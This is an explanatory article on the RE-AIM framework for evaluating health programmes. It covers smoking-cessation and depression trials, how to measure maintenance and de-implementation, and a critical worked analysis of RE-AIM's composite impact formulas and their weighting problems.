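RE-AIM's standard example of delivery changing an effect is a hospital smoking programme that succeeded when a trained counsellor delivered it and failed when respiratory therapists did, although the results of the original trials are more complicated than this.

In the first trial, published in 1993, an experienced counsellor spent 20 minutes at each smoker's bedside. Patients also received a 12-minute video, self-help materials and one or two follow-up calls. *Cost-effectiveness of a hospital-based smoking cessation intervention* (Meenan et al., 1998) estimated the programme's cost at $159 per smoker and $3,697 for each additional person who quit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 4.3 extra quitters for every 100 smokers.

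A research project's counsellor leaves when the project ends. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the researchers next wanted to learn whether regular hospital staff could run a similar programme permanently and at low cost. They chose respiratory therapists, who treat patients with breathing problems, to do the formal counselling.

*Implementation and effectiveness of a brief smoking-cessation intervention for hospital patients* (Stevens, Glasgow and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,173 smokers to the programme or to usual care. A year later, 14.2% of the programme group and 13.6% of the usual-care group said they had not smoked for at least six months, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers compared everyone assigned to each group, whether or not a therapist had counselled them, and counted as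 smokers any patients they could not trace.

Stevens and colleagues found two causes for the programme's failure. The therapists did not reach many of the patients, and their counselling was less effective than the professional counsellors' had been in the same hospitals. Even a skilled therapist with a full list of patients to treat could have missed many smokers before they went home. The usual retelling mentions only who delivered the programme, which makes the failure sound like a lack of skill. They recommended professional counsellors whose main responsibility is the programme, which would address both problems.

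The trial is also weaker evidence of failure than the retelling implies. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference of 0.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points either way. That range just includes the first trial's effect of 4.3 points. The comparison of counsellors with therapists is also between two trials run at different times, not between randomly assigned groups, so differences in the patients or in the care that everyone received may explain part of the gap.

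Regular staff can sometimes deliver enough of an intervention. Glasgow and colleagues cite a study of Tobacco Tactics, a streamlined programme that nurses ran in three community hospitals while two others continued with usual care. Nurses in the three hospitals gave significantly more advice, counselling, medication and printed material. These results measure delivery, not quitting, but they are evidence against the general claim that hospital staff are too busy to help smokers.

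### How effectiveness already contains implementation

The therapists' result of 0.6 points is a measure of effectiveness, and it already includes every patient they missed. Suppose they counselled 60% of the smokers assigned to them, counselling raised the quit rate by one percentage point among those who received it, and the others gained nothing. Then:

measured effect = share who received it × effect on those who received it = 0.60 × 1 point = 0.6 points

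An evaluator who multiplied the 0.6 points by the 60% delivery rate to allow for poor implementation would get 0.36 points, but would be counting the missed patients twice.

She does need to adjust the effect if she applies it to a place where delivery will differ. Suppose the counsellor in the first trial reached 90% of patients, and a new hospital expects its staff to reach 60%. The first trial's effect of 4.3 points already reflects 90% delivery, so she should multiply it by 60/90, which gives about 2.9 points. With these invented rates, missed patients would account for 1.4 points of the drop from 4.3 to 0.6. Weaker counselling, chance and differences between the trials would account for the other 2.3.

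The adjustment assumes that the effect rises in proportion to delivery, which may not be true. Dropping one component may make no difference, or it may make the programme ineffective. The patients whom staff miss may also be those with the shortest stays, who are perhaps less ill and less worried about smoking. Because counselled and uncounselled patients probably differed from the start, an evaluator can't find the effect of full delivery by comparing them.

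An evaluator needs to measure both effectiveness and implementation, even though the measured effect already depends on how well the programme was delivered. If a hospital programme has no effect when staff delivered nearly all of it, the hospital should look for a different programme. If it has no effect when staff delivered only a third of it, the hospital has learned little about whether the programme could work, and might do better to free up staff time and try again.

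Reach can overlap with implementation too. In the trial, the missed smokers had already joined the study, so missing them was a failure of implementation. A hospital running the same programme as routine care has no list of trial participants, so it might count only the smokers who received counselling as reached. This is reasonable if the evaluator measures the quit rate among those same smokers. If she uses the lower rate across everyone eligible, she again counts the missed patients twice, once in reach and once in the quit rate.

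## Maintenance: whether effects last and whether organisations keep going

Evaluators can measure reach, effectiveness, adoption and implementation while a programme is running, but they have to return later to measure maintenance. The "M" in RE-AIM covers two outcomes, either of which can occur without the other: participants still benefit some time after their last contact with the programme, and settings still deliver it after the research funding ends.

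Suppose two clinics run similar courses for smokers, and each year's course produces 30 quitters. The first clinic closes its course after one year because the grant has ended, but 24 of its 30 quitters never smoke again. It has good individual maintenance but no setting-level maintenance. The second clinic runs its course for five years, so it has good setting-level maintenance, but its individual maintenance is poor because 27 of each year's 30 quitters relapse. Its five courses produce 15 lasting quitters in total, fewer than the first clinic's single course. The second clinic needs a way to prevent relapse, whereas the first needed money to continue.

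At the setting level, Glasgow and colleagues assess maintenance by how far a programme has become part of an organisation's routine practice or policy. As with adoption, they look at the share of settings that continue the programme, how representative those settings are, and why settings continue, change or stop it.

The two levels sometimes depend on each other. Glasgow and colleagues note that people often need continuing support to keep the benefit. If a patient keeps taking his tablets only because the clinic phones him every week, his benefit will last only as long as the clinic keeps calling. Measuring him six months after the last call would show how much he needs the calls, but not how well he would do in a clinic that intends to continue them.

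### The six-month convention

By default, RE-AIM users measure individual maintenance six months after the intervention ends. Glasgow and colleagues admit that the framework's developers chose this period "somewhat arbitrarily".

Six months can be too short to detect a slow decline. If 5% of the remaining quitters relapse every month, about 74% are still not smoking after six months, but only 29% after two years. An evaluator who stopped at six months would report a fairly durable effect. In practice, the relapse rate may fall with time, so the two-year figure could be higher than 29%, but the evaluator would need a later measurement to know.

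Shelton, Chambers and Glasgow (2020), in *An Extension of RE-AIM to Enhance Sustainability*, treat results at six months as a sign of early maintenance only. They recommend measuring again at least one year after a setting introduces the programme, and then every three to twelve months. They also want staff, managers and community members to help decide which results to track and how often.

This lets evaluators choose a period that suits the problem. A vaccination reminder has achieved its purpose once the patient has had the injection, whereas people can regain lost weight over several years. Where months are the wrong unit, an evaluator could count the school years that a classroom programme lasts, or the model generations through which AI developers keep using a safety method.

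An evaluator should also state when the maintenance period begins. Glasgow and colleagues count the six months from the end of treatment, but Shelton and colleagues count from when a setting first delivers the programme. If a course lasts a year, the second method puts the six-month point before anyone has finished.

### A depression programme in eleven veterans' clinics

Fortney, Enderle and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation outcomes of evidence-based quality improvement for depression*, followed a programme in 11 clinics run by private contractors for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The clinics belonged to three medical centres. At each centre, a nurse telephoned patients with depression to check their symptoms and treatment, and a psychiatrist supervised the nurse remotely. Researchers and local staff had adapted the programme together. The study was small and had no random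 assignment.

The researchers returned about a year after the last clinic enrolled its first patient, when research funds no longer paid the clinical staff. Ten of the 11 clinics (91%) were still using the programme. Based on interviews with clinic directors and medical centre chiefs, the researchers placed seven of them at "integration", the second-highest of five levels of use, and two at "mechanical", the lowest.

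This is a good result, but the 11 clinics' decisions were not independent. One nurse served all the clinics of a medical centre, so a clinic could continue simply by referring patients to her, and only three organisations had to keep paying for the service. The researchers had chosen those three partly because they were willing and regional leaders expected them to succeed. The teams had also designed the programme to help the centres meet official targets for depression care, and the directors' bonuses depended on such targets. Designing the programme around these targets may explain much of its survival, and a planner elsewhere could try the same approach.

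Programmes can continue while benefiting few patients. In the first year, this programme enrolled 298 of 3,296 patients with a depression diagnosis (9%), or about 27 per clinic. Fortney and colleagues point out that many of the others were probably already well or stable on medication, so reach among those who needed help may have been higher. The study followed patients only while they were in the programme, so it provides no evidence on whether they stayed well afterwards.

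Keeping a programme going also spreads its start-up cost over more patients. Planning took staff time worth about $93,000, or $311 for each patient who enrolled in the first year. If the clinics enrolled as many patients in the second year without further planning, the planning cost per patient would fall to about $156, though the nurse's salary would continue.

### A lifestyle tool in six Swedish clinics

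The second study tested whether extra support at the start makes a new practice last. In 2008, researchers introduced touch-screen computers at six Swedish primary care clinics. Patients used them to answer questions about alcohol and exercise and received advice based on their answers. Staff were supposed to encourage patients to use the computers. Three clinics received planned support based on theories of how organisations change, including a trial period before staff used the computers with patients. The other three received a minimal introduction.

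In *Applying the RE-AIM framework to evaluate two implementation strategies*, Carlfjord, Andersson and colleagues compared the two groups after nine months, using clinic data and a questionnaire that 73% of 159 staff answered. The clinics with planned support did significantly better on reach, effectiveness and adoption, but not on implementation. The doctoral thesis *The Challenge of Changing Practice* reports that the differences had levelled out by 24 months.

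Either the supported clinics had slipped back, which seems more likely, or the others had caught up. *Internet Applications for Screening and Brief Interventions for Alcohol* describes a computerised programme in Swedish primary care that reached many patients at first but then declined, even though many staff considered it important.

Staff interviews suggest some reasons. For *Staff perceptions of addressing lifestyle in primary health care*, Carlfjord, Lindberg and Andersson (2012) interviewed 30 employees across the six clinics after two years. At one clinic, the two people most enthusiastic about lifestyle work had left, and staff missed a former manager who had pushed them to do it. Employees at other clinics said that urgent work such as vaccination campaigns displaced prevention. They saw the tool as a complement to other methods, partly because it covered only alcohol and exercise.

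The study had three clinics in each group, so a few resignations at one clinic could erase a difference between the groups. It is therefore weak evidence that planned support never has lasting effects, though it is better evidence that a lead at nine months may not last.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with the veterans' clinics is that the programme was their nurses' job, while the Swedish tool depended on busy people remembering to mention it. But the two studies also differed in country, illness and length of follow-up. The American researchers checked after about a year and might have found fewer active clinics after two.

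### Repeated measurement under changing conditions

Clinics lose staff, change their record systems and receive new treatment guidelines, and their patients change too. An organisation that never changed the original protocol might be following one that newer evidence had overtaken. Shelton and colleagues argue that evaluators have too often used RE-AIM once, as if its results would stay the same. They want evaluators to measure all five dimensions repeatedly, so that staff can see when a programme is losing patients or no longer works and can adapt it. They call a programme's capacity to change over its lifetime "evolvability".

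Asking only whether a programme continued would miss most such changes. *Comparing multi-level and system-level strategies for the sustainability-implementation phase* reports on three clinics in New York State already running a depression programme similar to the veterans' one. Over the study period, the share of enrolled patients who had clinical contact rose from 49% to 63%. Psychiatric consultation for patients who were not recovering fell from 33% to 8%, but the programme's effectiveness rate still rose from 28% to 37%. Three clinics are too few to show that the consultations were unnecessary, but the figures give managers a reason to investigate whether they were.

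Shelton and colleagues also want evaluators to track equity over time. Like an adoption rate, a continuation rate can hide a gap between rich and poor districts. Such a gap would not be surprising, since organisations with few resources often depend on unreliable grants and lack the staff to continue once a project ends (*Applying an equity lens to assess context and implementation*). *Making the connection between health equity and sustainability* recommends planning for this early and monitoring every group and setting, which leaves time to help struggling clinics.

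The 2020 extension consists of proposals and hypotheses, not results. One hypothesis is that programmes will last longer if staff assess them repeatedly and act on what they find. Simply comparing organisations that do this with those that don't could not settle the question, because well-run organisations are probably more likely both to assess their programmes and to keep them going. Repeated measurement costs money, and Shelton and colleagues concede that some settings will not be able to keep measuring health effects. A clinic could count its participants every quarter and check their health less often.

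### When stopping is a success

A simple continuation rate counts every dropped programme as a failure, even when the organisation replaces it with a more effective one. Suppose ten clinics start a programme for smokers and four later drop it. Three of the four switched to a programme with a higher quit rate, and the fourth lost its only trained nurse. The continuation rate is 60%, but nine of the ten clinics still help smokers to quit.

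Shelton and colleagues use the term "de-implementation" for removing or replacing an intervention that is ineffective, harmful, too costly or no longer suited to its setting. The hospital programme delivered by respiratory therapists would have been a reasonable candidate, because it had no detectable effect on quitting. If the hospitals had kept it for ten years, they would have scored well on setting-level maintenance while their patients gained little or nothing.

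One clinic in a later study of the Swedish tool, which covered 22 other clinics, may be a real case. In *Association between organizational climate and perceptions and use of an innovation*, Carlfjord and Festin found that this clinic was very open to new ideas but made little use of the tool after two years. Its staff also saw the least need for it. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the clinic had other ways of dealing with patients' habits. If so, its patients lost nothing, but the researchers had not measured how well the other methods worked.

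Stopping a programme can reasonably be called de-implementation if the people it served are at least as well off afterwards. A closure for lack of money will usually fail that test, though a manager may describe it as de-implementation. It helps to agree in advance on the grounds for stopping, such as a quit rate no better than usual care's after two years. When a setting stops a programme, the evaluator should record why and what replaced it.

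### Why researchers measure maintenance least

de Moel-Mandel, Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising the implementation of digital-supported interventions*, checked 27 studies of digital programmes for people with heart disease against a list of RE-AIM items. The studies reported 75% of the items on effectiveness, 67% on reach, 54% on adoption and 36% on implementation, but only 11% on maintenance. Glasgow and colleagues describe a similar neglect of maintenance in studies that set out to use RE-AIM.

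The 11% is an average of four items:

| Maintenance item | Share of the 27 studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Patients' outcomes after the programme ended | 37% |
| Whether the programme continued | 7% |
| Whether other settings took it up | 0% |
| Cost of keeping it going | 0% |

These are rates of reporting, so some of the programmes may have continued without anyone publishing the fact. De Moel-Mandel and colleagues searched for follow-up papers but did not contact the researchers. All but one of the studies were randomised trials, designed mainly to test whether the programme worked, and a paper published soon after a trial cannot describe what a hospital did two years later.

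Short grants can make maintenance hard to evaluate. A research team with two years of funding might spend six months recruiting and then run a 12-month programme. The last participants would finish in month 18 and have their six-month follow-up in month 24, just as the funding ends. Nobody would be left to analyse the results or find out whether the clinic will continue the programme. De Moel-Mandel and colleagues suggest that funding shortfalls may have prevented some teams from evaluating maintenance.

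Participants also drop out. Suppose a course ends with 100 quitters, and six months later the evaluator can trace only 60 of them, of whom 45 (75%) are still not smoking. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 45%, if all the missing people have relapsed, to 85%, if none has. Glasgow and colleagues note that many people are lost in the six months after a programme unless its staff stay in touch. But regular calls may help people to stay off cigarettes, so an evaluator who makes them is no longer measuring what happens after contact ends.

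Even when participants are still easy to find, nobody may be responsible for following them after a study ends. The researchers stop giving out their questionnaires, and the clinic has no particular reason to replace them. Glasgow and colleagues therefore want health systems to agree to collect the relevant data after the research phase. Existing records can supply some of it. Nilsagård and Nilsing-Strid (2026), in *Sustainability of implementation of health-promotion practice in primary healthcare*, compared five Swedish care centres with five matched ones by counting the health-promotion activities that staff had entered in medical records. A clinic could cheaply continue such a count for years, but it would probably have to ask its patients whether they were still exercising.

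## Combining the dimensions into one estimate

A programme can do fairly well on every dimension and still help only a small share of the people who need it. Suppose 6,400 people in a region could benefit from a new treatment for back pain, and half of them attend clinics that adopt it (3,200). Half of these patients accept the treatment (1,600), staff deliver it properly to half of those who accept (800), and it works for half of those (400). The benefit depends on continuing treatment, and only half of the 400 attend clinics that keep offering it (200). A year later, half of these 200 patients still feel better, which is 100 of the original 6,400 people, or 1.6%.

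Studts (2026), in *Application of the Reach, Effectiveness, Adoption, Implementation, and Maintenance (RE-AIM) Framework*, teaches a version that halves the estimate five times, leaving 3.1%. The back-pain example halves it a sixth time because it splits maintenance into clinics that continue and patients who stay well.

Glasgow (2024), in *Current and Future use of RE-AIM and its PRISM Expansion*, starts with a perfectly effective intervention and keeps 70% at each of five steps, which leaves 17%. He uses the same arithmetic for inequality. If a disadvantaged group does 30% worse than everyone else on reach, adoption, implementation and maintenance, but equally well on effectiveness, it gets 24% of the benefit that others get (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

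Because the shares multiply, raising any one of them by some proportion raises the total by the same proportion. If the back-pain treatment worked for everyone who got it properly, 200 people would benefit instead of 100. Persuading every clinic to adopt it would have the same result. If a programme works for 80% of participants but reaches 5% of those eligible, better recruitment could therefore raise the total much more than a better treatment could. The success rate can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%, while reach could double four times, to 80%.

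### Individual-level impact

In 2006, Glasgow and colleagues proposed formulas for calculating impact from a programme's actual results. Most of them combine only two dimensions, partly because few studies had reported more than two. The basic measure of individual-level impact is the participation rate multiplied by an effect size. The full version, RE(1), also has penalties for unrepresentative participants, harms and unequal effects:

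RE(1) = (P − D) × (K − N − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Participation rate: participants as a share of the eligible people invited |
| D | Median effect size of the differences between participants and those who declined |
| K | Median effect size on the key outcomes |
| N | Median effect size on negative outcomes, such as a worse quality of life |
| V | Median effect size of the differences in benefit between groups, such as men and women |

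To find D, the evaluator calculates an effect size for each characteristic compared, such as age or income, and takes the median, which limits the influence of one extreme value. The three penalties are zero, and RE(1) equals P × K, if participants resemble everyone else, all groups benefit equally and nobody is harmed. Glasgow and colleagues recommend replacing the effectiveness score with long-term results once these are available.

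Two further formulas build on RE(1). For a policymaker choosing between health problems, RE(2) takes account of how common each problem is:

RE(2) = prevalence of the problem × RE(1)

Suppose 14% of a city's adults smoke and 50% are inactive. A smoking programme with an RE(1) of 0.03 has an RE(2) of 0.0042. An exercise programme with an RE(1) of 0.02 has an RE(2) of 0.010, more than twice as high, because far more adults are inactive than smoke.

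RE(3) measures efficiency:

RE(3) = (cost of the programme − cost of the control) / (RE(1) of the programme − RE(1) of the control)

If a programme costs $60,000 more than usual care and raises RE(1) by 0.03, its RE(3) is $2 million per unit of impact. A unit of impact is not a patient, so the figure means little until the evaluator compares it with another programme's. A second programme for the same population that cost $195,000 more than usual care and raised RE(1) by 0.078 would have an RE(3) of $2.5 million per unit. It would have the larger impact but be less efficient. Glasgow and colleagues advise repeating the calculation under different assumptions.

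### Setting-level impact, the profile and the average

The setting-level formula, AI(1), multiplies adoption by implementation. Adoption has separate terms for settings and staff, and each term has its own penalty:

AI(1) = (S − D₁) × (T − D₂) × (C − D₃)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Share of settings that adopt the programme |
| D₁ | Median effect size of the differences between settings that adopt and those that do not |
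| T | Share of staff who agree to deliver it |
| D₂ | Median effect size of the differences between staff who agree and those who do not |
| C | Median delivery rate across the programme's components and staff |
| D₃ | Median effect size of the differences in delivery between types of staff |

Suppose 40% of clinics adopt a programme, 80% of their staff take part and the median delivery rate is 85%. Subtracting penalties of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 from these rates makes AI(1) 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.18.

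Some kinds of setting serve many more people than others, so a second formula multiplies by their number and size:

AI(2) = AI(1) × number of target settings × average number of people each one serves

If the region has 200 clinics with 500 patients each, AI(2) is 18,000. This is a rough measure of how many people the programme could serve through clinics, which a planner might compare with the figure for schools or churches. It does not measure how many people would benefit, because the formula leaves out patient participation and the programme's effect. If the programme excludes some clinics, such as those without electronic records, the evaluator has to reduce the multiplier to match.

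Glasgow and colleagues also offer two simpler summaries. The RE-AIM profile is a graph with a score from 0 to 100 for each dimension. The RE-AIM average is the mean of four of those scores: reach, adoption, implementation, and either effectiveness or maintenance, depending on when the evaluator measures.

None of these formulas multiplies all five dimensions, although users often attribute such a score to the framework. NCCMT gives this score as R × E × A × I × M, with each dimension on a scale from 0 to 1. In his 2024 talk, Glasgow likewise suggested putting every measured dimension on that scale and multiplying them.

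### Choosing between two smoking programmes

Glasgow and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented choice facing a state health department. It can offer smokers a series of telephone calls, which many will accept but have a modest effect, or group sessions with medication, which fewer will attend but help participants much more.

| Input | Telephone | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate (P) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
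| Penalty for unrepresentative participants (D) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Effect on key outcomes (K) | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Negative outcomes (N) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalty for unequal effects (V) | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The individual-level scores are:

Telephone: (0.80 − 0.05) × (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.15) = 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03

Group: (0.25 − 0.12) × (0.65 − 0.01 − 0.04) = 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.078

Based on these scores, the department would choose the group sessions. But clinics would find the telephone programme easier to adopt and deliver consistently, and Glasgow and colleagues assume setting-level scores of 0.22 for the telephone programme and 0.04 for the group sessions. They conclude that a department planning for the whole state would probably choose the telephone programme, especially once it considered cost.

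They did not test how much the result depends on the penalties. The same inputs make that easy to check, and in the table below only the RE(1) scores are theirs:

| Calculation | Telephone | Group | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P × K, with no penalties | 0.160 | 0.163 | Almost tied |
| (P − D) × (K − N), with no penalty for unequal effects | 0.143 | 0.083 | Telephone |
| RE(1), with all penalties | 0.030 | 0.078 | Group |
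| RE(1) × AI(1) | 0.0066 | 0.0031 | Telephone |

The telephone programme scores lower at the individual level only because of the 0.15 penalty for unequal effects. If that penalty were below about 0.086, the programme would score higher at both levels.

A penalty this large is hard to justify. If the 0.15 is the gap in benefit between women and men, and half the participants are women, an average effect of 0.20 means 0.275 for women and 0.125 for men. Subtracting 0.15 from the average leaves 0.05, less than half of what the men gained. A department that cared only about the group that gained least would use 0.125 for the telephone programme and, by the same reasoning, 0.63 for the group sessions. After the penalties for harms and unrepresentative participants, the telephone programme would still score slightly higher, at 0.086 against 0.081. The formula therefore favours the group sessions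 on grounds of fairness, even though the participants who gain least would do slightly better overall under the telephone programme.

Multiplying the individual-level and setting-level scores gives the telephone programme about twice the combined score of the group sessions. This result depends on the setting-level scores, for which Glasgow and colleagues give no inputs. If the group sessions had a setting-level score of 0.085 instead of 0.04, the two programmes would tie.

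### Subtracting effect sizes from percentages

One problem is that the formulas subtract quantities in different units. A participation rate is a share of people, while an effect size is a number of standard deviations. If participants are on average half a year older than those who declined, and ages have a standard deviation of ten years, the effect size is 0.05. There is no reason to treat that age gap as equivalent to losing five participants out of every 100 people invited.

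Subtraction also has a much greater effect on programmes with low participation. A penalty of 0.12 removes nearly half of a 25% participation rate but only 15% of an 80% rate. When the penalty is larger than the rate, reach becomes negative.

*Evaluating an Insurance-Sponsored Weight Management Program With the RE-AIM Model, West Virginia* (Abildso, Zizzi and Reger-Nash, 2010) examined a programme that a public employees' insurer offered through local gyms and clinics. Of an estimated 32,878 eligible members, 1,952 (5.9%) had enrolled. Women and middle-aged people were overrepresented among them, with an average effect size of 0.093. The 2006 formula subtracts this effect size from the participation rate, so it would have given a reach of 0.059 − 0.093 = −0.034, which is meaningless for a programme with nearly 2,000 participants.

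Abildso and colleagues multiplied by one minus the penalty instead:

reach = 0.059 × (1 − 0.093) = 0.054

They also used only effect sizes that cannot exceed 1, since the common version has no upper limit and does not fit a scale from 0 to 1. With these changes, no score can be negative. If the health department treated all three penalties this way, the telephone programme would score 0.128 and the group sessions 0.136. This result is close to the tie without penalties and far from the earlier scores of 0.03 and 0.078.

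Two negative scores can also produce a positive estimate. If reach is −0.05 and effectiveness is −0.10, their product is +0.005, and it rises as either score gets worse. An evaluator who published only the product would report a failing programme as a mild success.

Negative values may explain a puzzling comparison of two diabetes programmes. In *Using RE-AIM metrics to evaluate diabetes self-management support interventions* (2006), Glasgow, Nelson and colleagues compared the Diabetes Health Connection with Diabetes Priority, which relied on the usual staff of 30 primary care offices. The Connection had higher adoption among offices (20% against 6%) and staff (79% against 70%), and its delivery varied less between staff. Multiplying the adoption rates gives 0.16 for the Connection and 0.04 for Diabetes Priority, yet they report that Diabetes Priority did better on setting-level impact. According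 to Abildso and colleagues, the subtractions produced negative values in this study. If the clinics that joined the Connection differed greatly from those that did not, the penalty for unrepresentative settings could have exceeded its 20% adoption rate.

### Dimensions that depend on each other

Multiplying the shares is exact when the evaluator measures each one among the people left after the previous step, as in the back-pain example. In practice, she may have an adoption rate that counts clinics, a participation rate from the few clinics that joined, and an effect from a trial elsewhere. Multiplying these assumes that the dimensions are independent, for example that clinics that adopt a programme have as many patients as those that refuse.

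Suppose five clinics have 900 patients each and five have 100, and half of the ten adopt a programme that 40% of their patients join. Multiplying adoption by reach gives 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which would be 1,000 of the 5,000 patients. The true number is 1,800 if the large clinics adopted the programme and 200 if the small ones did. The evaluator can avoid this error by using the share of patients whose clinics adopted the programme instead of the share of clinics. A link between adoption and effectiveness is harder to correct for, and would arise if the clinics most eager to adopt also got the best results. The size of the error depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate.

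Some dimensions also overlap. Measured effectiveness already reflects implementation: Healthcare Economist's *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (2024) defines effectiveness as implementation × efficacy. Multiplying all five dimensions therefore counts implementation twice if E is effectiveness rather than efficacy. NCCMT's description allows E to be either and uses the same formula for both.

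Reach and adoption can overlap in the same way. In West Virginia, 31 of 352 suitable facilities offered the weight programme, an adoption rate of 8.8%. Reach was 5.9%, the share of all eligible members in the state who enrolled. Because eligible members included people who lived far from any of the 31 facilities, this figure already reflected the shortage of sites. Multiplying the two rates would count that shortage twice and give about 0.5%, far below actual enrolment. Abildso and colleagues avoided this by reporting individual-level and setting-level impact separately.

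The overlap between dimensions is hard to avoid for laws and regulations. In *Applying the RE-AIM Framework to Assess the Public Health Impact*, Jilcott, Ammerman and colleagues (2007) point out that a policy's reach depends on whether governments adopt it, whether officials enforce it and whether people comply. They advise against evaluating any of the five dimensions in isolation.

*Comparing, Contrasting, and Integrating Dissemination and Implementation Outcomes* defines a later composite, "penetration", as reach × adoption × maintenance by organisations. Here too, the multiplication works if reach is the share of people in the adopting settings who take part. The product measures how far a programme has spread but leaves out effectiveness, so a useless programme could still score highly.

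### Weights and the choice of measures

NCCMT notes that the developers assumed equal weights for the five dimensions and that nobody knows the true relationship between them. The assumption is easiest to defend when the estimate is a count of people, because losing half the patients when clinics refuse reduces the total as much as losing half when patients refuse.

Equal weights are much harder to defend for an average, because a high score on one dimension can make up for a very low score on another. The West Virginia programme scored 5.4 for reach, 43.8 for effectiveness, 8.8 for adoption and 91.4 for implementation. These scores average 37, even though the programme enrolled only about one eligible member in 17. If nobody had enrolled and the other three scores had stayed the same, the average would still be 36.

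The choice of measure within each dimension can matter even more than the weights. Medina-Jaudes, Carmone and colleagues (2023), in *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction*, evaluated a first-aid garment for women who are bleeding heavily in pregnancy or after birth. It compresses the abdomen and legs, which buys time to get the woman to a hospital. The programme introduced it at 143 public health facilities in northern Zambia. For each dimension, the evaluators chose the measure they considered most relevant, but they had published others:

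| Dimension | Measure in the score | Another published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Facilities that had used the garment: 88% | Facilities with at least two trained staff: 55% |
| Effectiveness | Uses that were clinically appropriate: 97% | Women with a documented recovery from shock: 63% |
| Adoption | Providers who approved of introducing it: 97% | Providers confident in using it: 92% |
| Implementation | Average test score after training: 79% | Clinical staff who passed the test: 57% |
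| Maintenance | Facilities with a working garment: 99% | Facilities reporting no failure in replacing used garments: 93% |

The product of the evaluators' measures is 0.65, and the product of the other measures is 0.17. Neither is an estimate of lives saved, because the reach measure is based on facilities rather than women and the effectiveness measure on correct use rather than survival. Medina-Jaudes and colleagues acknowledge that deaths would have been a better outcome measure. The abstract also calls the 0.65 an average, but the average of the same five figures is 0.92.

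They interpret 0.65 as a public health impact that is "not equivocal". A score can support that interpretation only if readers know what other programmes typically score. In 2006, Glasgow and colleagues warned that absolute scores could not yet be interpreted because too few studies had reported several dimensions. Typical scores would be hard to establish even now, because studies calculate their indices differently. Abildso and colleagues found that no two studies had used the same method.

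Researchers can rank sites against each other instead of giving them absolute scores. *Identifying Best Practices for WISEWOMAN Programs Using a Mixed-Methods Evaluation* (Besculides, Zaveri and colleagues, 2005) describes this approach for WISEWOMAN, an American programme that offers uninsured women heart-disease screening and help with diet and exercise. Within each of five state or tribal projects, researchers ranked the local sites on several measures per dimension. They converted the average ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, then averaged across dimensions. From each project, they chose two high-scoring sites and one low-scoring site for interviews and visits.

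Ranks were good enough for that purpose because the researchers only needed sites that differed, but ranks would be misleading as a measure of impact. Three sites that reached 51%, 50% and 5% of eligible women would score 100, 50 and 0 for reach, even though the first two were practically identical. If all three had reached under 5%, the best would still score 100.

In *Beyond effectiveness*, Farris, Will and colleagues (2007) used data from the same programme to examine how the judgement of success changes when the criterion is effectiveness alone, reach and effectiveness, or all five dimensions. They concluded that RE-AIM may provide a richer measure of the factors behind a programme's success. This information can help staff decide what to change, but a funder would still need other grounds for choosing among the three criteria.

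Missing data can also inflate the estimate. An evaluator who has not measured maintenance might leave it out of the product, which amounts to assuming that nothing was lost. In Studts's example, leaving out one of the five halvings would double the score from 3.1% to 6.2%. A team that followed its patients for a year could then score worse than a team that stopped measuring early, even if their programmes were equally good.

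### When a profile is better than a score

Glasgow and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They called their indices speculative and conceded that combining dimensions involves value judgements. They also said that nobody can prove that multiplying reach by effectiveness is better than adding them or using a weighted average. They still considered the calculation useful because it makes the values and priorities behind a decision explicit.

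That defence is fair if the decision-makers see the calculations. In the smoking example, a health department could then see that its choice at the individual level depended on how heavily it penalised unequal effects, and discuss whether it agreed with the penalty. If it received only the scores of 0.03 and 0.078, it would adopt the penalty without knowing it.

A profile is better when the purpose is to improve a programme. Abildso and colleagues presented their separate scores to the West Virginia insurer, which used them as evidence for changing the programme to address low reach, low adoption and poor long-term results among participants. A single number could not have shown which of these to work on. A profile also lets the evaluator leave a visible gap where she has no data, but she must still decide how to turn an effect size into a score out of 100.

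A profile also doesn't show which of two programmes is better overall when each is stronger on different dimensions. Jilcott and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which dimensions matter most and giving those results the greatest weight. Glasgow similarly advised in 2024 asking stakeholders which outcomes have the highest priority and making those the primary ones. Agreeing on priorities before the results arrive makes it harder to choose weights that favour a preferred programme.

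A single figure is easiest to defend when the evaluator can follow one population through every step, as in the back-pain example. She can then report, without effect sizes or penalties, that 100 of 6,400 people still benefited after a year, and also show how many were lost at each step.

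## How RE-AIM is used in planning, monitoring and pragmatic research

An evaluator who finds after a year that only 100 of 6,400 patients benefited from a treatment can tell the next team where the losses occurred, but it is too late to help the current team. If the current team had gone through the five RE-AIM dimensions before it started, it might have found out why half the clinics would refuse and offered them something simpler.

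As early as 2005, Klesges and colleagues described a workgroup that used RE-AIM to suggest how behaviour-change researchers could plan their studies as well as evaluate them. In 2018, Harden and colleagues recommended using the framework before, during and after a programme, and pointed out that a team can begin at any of these stages. A clinic whose head office has already ordered it to start a programme can still use RE-AIM to monitor delivery.

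Glasgow and Estabrooks describe an international research network that wanted to prevent falls among people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease of the nervous system that can affect balance. Before designing a programme, the researchers used RE-AIM questions to structure discussions with clinicians, people with MS, and representatives of professional and MS societies. The discussions produced 17 recommendations for organisations thinking of offering such a programme.

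At that stage nobody could know how many falls the programme would prevent, what it would cost or whether it would last. The network's initial estimates came from a quiz on the RE-AIM website, which scores each dimension from 1 to 10. The score reflects how far a team has dealt with the issues in that dimension, so an 8 for adoption does not mean that 80% of clinics will agree to adopt the programme.

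### Six plain questions

"Pragmatic" has two meanings in writing about RE-AIM. A pragmatic trial tests a programme under ordinary conditions, with typical patients and regular staff. Pragmatic use of the framework means focusing on the dimensions that matter most to the people involved, usually because they lack the resources to measure all five. A well-funded pragmatic trial could still measure all five dimensions.

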